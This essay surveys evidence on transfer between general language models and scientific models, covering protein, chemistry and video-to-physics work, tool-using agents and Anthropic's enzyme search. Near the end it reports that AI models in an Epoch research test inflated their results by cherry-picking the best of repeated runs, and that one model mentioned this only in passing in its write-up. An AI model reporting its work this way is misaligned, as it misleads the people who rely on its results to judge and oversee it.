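Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pretraining by how much data it replaces. They trained networks on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and worked out how much more Python a network would have needed to do equally well from scratch. When Python was scarce, the extra amount was roughly

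D_T ≈ 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters in the network. With 10 million characters and 100 million parameters, D_T is about 380 million characters, so the English text did the work of 38 times as much Python as the network received.

Doubling the fine-tuning data increases D_T by only 13 per cent, so pretraining matters less as the fine-tuning data grows, as it did for the airfoils. Doubling the size of the network increases D_T by 30 per cent. These figures apply only to transfer from English to Python, and transfer from Python to English could be much stronger or weaker.

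### From language to proteins and molecules

An early test of transfer to proteins used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the layers that do most of the model's processing and trained only the small remaining parts, including the input and output layers. One task was to assign a protein sequence to one of 1,195 known folds. The test proteins came from evolutionary groups missing from the training data. The table also includes two results from TAPE, an earlier protein benchmark by Rao and colleagues (2019).

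| Network | Earlier training | Correct folds |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly frozen transformer | English text | 12.7% |
| Mostly frozen transformer | None | 9.3% |
| Mostly frozen transformer | Images | 7.5% |
| Fully trained transformer | None | 9% |
| Fully trained transformer | Protein sequences | 21% |

Training on English helped a little, even though English and protein sequences share no vocabulary. Training on proteins helped far more. The frozen network's advantage may also have been partly due to the choice of training settings. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiments and tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network. They found that pretrained transformers matched or beat transformers trained from scratch on every task, but only when the whole network was fine-tuned. Language training was therefore a useful starting point, but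 the frozen layers weren't the general-purpose computer that the original paper's title suggests.

Larger language models had more knowledge that was useful in chemistry. In *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, Jablonka and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict whether the metals in an alloy would form a single uniform phase. After training on about 50 examples, it performed about as well as a specialised model trained on more than 1,000. GPT-3's training text presumably included a good deal about metals, so it may have transferred chemical facts rather than a general skill. The specialised model also had a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language training.

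Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a general language model, on 66 drug-development tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic or binds to a protein. The resulting model, TxGemma, matched or beat the best specialised models on 50 of the tasks, including 26 on which it beat them. A fine-tuned general model can therefore compete with specialised ones across much of the field. However, none of these tasks requires predicting the position of every atom in a protein, as AlphaFold does, so the results don't suggest that a language model could replace AlphaFold.

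### From video to physical simulation

Video generators are another source of general training, because they learn from recordings of moving objects and liquids. *PhysDial* (2026) describes how to turn one of them, the 1.3-billion-parameter text-to-video model Wan2.1, into a simulator. The method treats each physical quantity, such as pressure, as an image. Wan2.1's own encoder compresses these images, and the model predicts later ones. The method normalises each quantity before encoding it, so extra channels carry information such as the quantity's average and amplitude. This lets the model predict that a wave will die away.

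The new input layers start as copies of the old ones, so at the first training step the network computes exactly what the video model computed. Fine-tuning then adjusts the whole network to the simulations.

*Image Editing Models are Numerical Solvers* (2026) describes two other models that use the same approach. WinDiNet adapts a video model to predict wind around city buildings, and PhysiX (2025) starts a 4.5-billion-parameter simulator from a video generator's weights. *PhysiX* reports better results than earlier models on The Well, the collection of simulations that Walrus also trained on, and concludes that knowledge from natural videos carries over. That is plausible, but PhysiX also trained jointly on several kinds of simulation, which could account for part of its lead.

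Video models are better at making physical events look right than at predicting them. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) showed models the start of real events, such as dominoes falling, and compared the generated continuations with what happened. On a scale where 100 per cent is the agreement between two real recordings of the same event, the best model scored 29.5 per cent. OpenAI's Sora scored 10 per cent, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. Newer generators may score much higher, but work from 2026 still describes physical weaknesses. *PhysDial* found that the decoder of the video model Wan2.1 added fine artefacts to physical fields. The model also handled some fluid simulations poorly at the edges, where whatever leaves one side of the frame should re-enter on the other. *Image Editing Models are Numerical Solvers*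 identifies the gap between ordinary images and physical data as the central difficulty in reusing such models.

### From scientific data to general ability

There is less evidence in the other direction, and much of it concerns code or artificial patterns rather than proteins. *To Code, or Not To Code?* is the best template for such a test. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained language models with and without code and compared them on tasks that involve no programming. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent relative to training on text alone. Training on something other than prose can therefore improve reasoning in prose, though code contains many English words and people wrote it to express their reasoning.

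*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained language models on data without words before training them on text. The data consisted of grids of cells that change over time according to randomly chosen rules, and the models learned to predict the next state. Starting with 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6 per cent. It helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text, and the gains extended to tests of mathematics and programming.

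This is the strongest evidence that non-language data can build general ability, and it makes the idea behind the physical route more credible. But each grid followed its own rule rather than the laws of nature, so a model had to work out the rule from earlier states before it could predict the next one. Practice at working out rules may be what carried over to language. A protein archive gives much less of this practice, because every protein obeys the same physics and a network can learn the common patterns once.

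Data from physics simulations has also helped language models, though mainly with questions about physics. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026), researchers generated random scenes in a physics engine and turned the outcomes into written questions. They then trained language models on these questions by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to correct answers. Scores on International Physics Olympiad problems, which people wrote for students, rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. This shows transfer from simulation to reasoning about physics, but it doesn't show that the models improved at other subjects, such as history or programming.

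Training on a narrow domain can also reduce general ability. One version of TxGemma, trained only to make predictions about drugs, scored about 54 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. The general model it came from scored about 75 per cent. Part of this drop may have come from the model learning to answer in a fixed format. A version also trained on ordinary conversations scored about 74 per cent, so the drug data did not noticeably improve general knowledge even when the additional training prevented most of the loss.

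Whether a model's gains transfer seems to depend as much on how it is trained as on the subject. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 language models that had improved at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains had not transferred to other areas. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general ability. AlphaFold learned by matching known structures, which is closer to imitation, but the comparison is limited because AlphaFold had no general ability to lose.

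Some companies and institutes now train general models on large amounts of scientific data. Intern-S1, a Chinese model from 2025, was trained on 5 trillion additional tokens, about half of them from scientific fields, and did well on both scientific and general tests. Its developers didn't train a matching model without the scientific data, so it is unclear from the scores whether that data improved its reasoning. Much of the data was text about science rather than raw measurements.

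A controlled test with proteins would need three language models of the same size and training budget: one trained on text alone, one on text and protein sequences, and a control on text and protein sequences with their residues shuffled. Suppose they scored 60, 63 and 63 per cent, respectively, on a test of reasoning. The shuffled sequences would have helped as much as the real ones, so the structure of proteins could not explain the gain. If the control scored 60 per cent instead, learning about real proteins would have improved reasoning.

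### General models that call specialised ones

Researchers often combine general and narrow models without transferring anything between them. The scientific agents that King surveys choose software for each step of their work. An early example, ChemCrow, connected a language model to specialist chemistry tools.

A language-model agent that needs a protein's shape can send the sequence to a predictor like AlphaFold and receive coordinates and confidence scores. It might then discard a design whose scores are low, or change a few residues and try again. The language model has to call the predictor at the right time and interpret its output, but it doesn't need any internal representation of how residues fit together.

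Anthropic's research workbench, Claude Science, works partly in this way. Anthropic says the workbench can connect Claude to the models and software a laboratory already uses, and that researchers have used it to predict protein structures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two Claude models used the workbench in August 2026 to design small proteins that attach to chosen targets. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs, and some bound several times more tightly than the best published result. Adaptyv says it and Anthropic are releasing the sequences and measurements.

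The molecules worked in a laboratory, which is a greater practical success than a high score on a quiz about proteins. But the result reflects the combined ability of the language models and whatever software they used. To measure the language models' own ability with proteins, researchers would have to repeat the test without the specialised software.

Tools can help even with simple steps. Anthropic describes a case in which several agents had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. With a retrieval program that returns the same result every time, their accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The models already had the general ability to do the task, but they weren't reliable without the program.

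Errors in an agent's tools also affect its decisions. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were little better than guessing at separating molecules that bind from those that don't, so an agent that relied on them to pick molecules would choose badly, however well it reasoned. A good agent might notice the problem from the literature or failed experiments and switch to another method, which the predictor alone cannot do.

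Jonah Cool of Anthropic made a similar distinction in an interview with Fortune (2026). He called AlphaFold's achievement incredible but said agents are "different", because they work with teams across the whole scientific process.

### Anthropic's enzyme search

The best-known attempt to have general-purpose agents make a discovery is Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems, which the company announced on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave the agents "only high-level direction". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours.

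They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, and picked out 3,500 candidate systems. They narrowed these to 20 and wrote a report on each. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, beside the gene for an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing, in which such repeats help guide an enzyme to its target.

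Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to notice the repeats and a partner gene next to the enzyme, a combination named ART. Human scientists then ran laboratory tests and found that an infecting virus's repeats were copied into short RNA molecules. The repeats therefore do something, but nobody knows what, and there is no evidence that ART can edit genes.

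Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already described the same patterns in unpublished research. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. According to Recul, he told CNN that "it is essentially the same finding", but he doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people and existing knowledge guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026).

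If Mestre's group found the pattern earlier, Claude's discovery was not the first, but it could still be evidence of ability if Claude made it independently. How much the agents contributed matters more to the question of general intelligence. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told reporters that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Someone had to decide what kind of pattern was worth looking for. If the initial prompt directed the agents to repeats beside reverse transcriptases, they deserve much less credit than if they chose that lead themselves.

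The search is still an example of general training helping with scientific data. Claude's training data included text about CRISPR, which probably helped it recognise why a row of repeats beside an enzyme might matter. A structure predictor could have suggested the enzyme's shape, but it could not have connected the neighbouring DNA with the history of gene editing.

A machine had also made discoveries long before general language models existed. King describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genetics in the 2000s. Adam formed hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, carried out the experiments and used the results to revise its hypotheses. Its knowledge was far narrower than Claude's, but it completed the whole cycle itself, whereas people did the laboratory work in Anthropic's search. Neither autonomy nor generality therefore guarantees the other.

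### Inventing a new training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test of more open-ended research than finding an unusual pattern in a large dataset. The research group Epoch AI, which reported the test in October 2026, asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training on text. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that people had recently published and the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

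Neither model came close to the human method's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of it. But Sol's method made training slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared results at similar running times and left out gains that didn't count. Sol also seems to have built its method from existing ones. Fable 5 produced no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the best scores. If chance makes the scores of such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the new method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as a way "to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

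Newer models had probably read about the human method during training, yet they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding it, and Fable 5.1 tried the same but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out. Owen and Bye stress that recent models would score far better than those of a year earlier, and a single task can't show how these systems perform in other fields.

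This task involved no proteins, forces or moving objects, so a poor representation of the physical world can't explain the models' failure. This matters for the argument about AlphaFold because general systems can fall short in research for reasons that better physical knowledge would not fix, including choosing experiments badly and reporting results dishonestly.

### The route to general ability and its requirements

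Companies built the general models of 2026 mainly by training them on text and code and then by reinforcement learning, not by extending a protein predictor to conversation, programming and mathematics. The success of protein models contributed indirectly, by encouraging investment and showing what neural networks could do.

General intelligence may still require physical representations. People have written a great deal about how objects fall, liquids flow and molecules react, so a language model may build some representation of the physical world from text. In Edamadaka and colleagues' comparison, language models represented small molecules somewhat as chemistry models did. But the language models Vafa and colleagues tested mostly failed to recognise gravitational forces in unlabelled numbers, so training on text may make a model much better at stating a physical law than at applying it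 to raw data.

Tools can make up for some of this, but not in every situation. A scientist designing a drug can wait a minute for a predictor to return a structure. A robot catching a falling glass needs a prediction within a fraction of a second, and it needs to be able to get one for any object that falls. Writing a separate tool for every object would be impractical, so such a robot probably needs its own broad physical model, whether learned from videos, simulations or experience.
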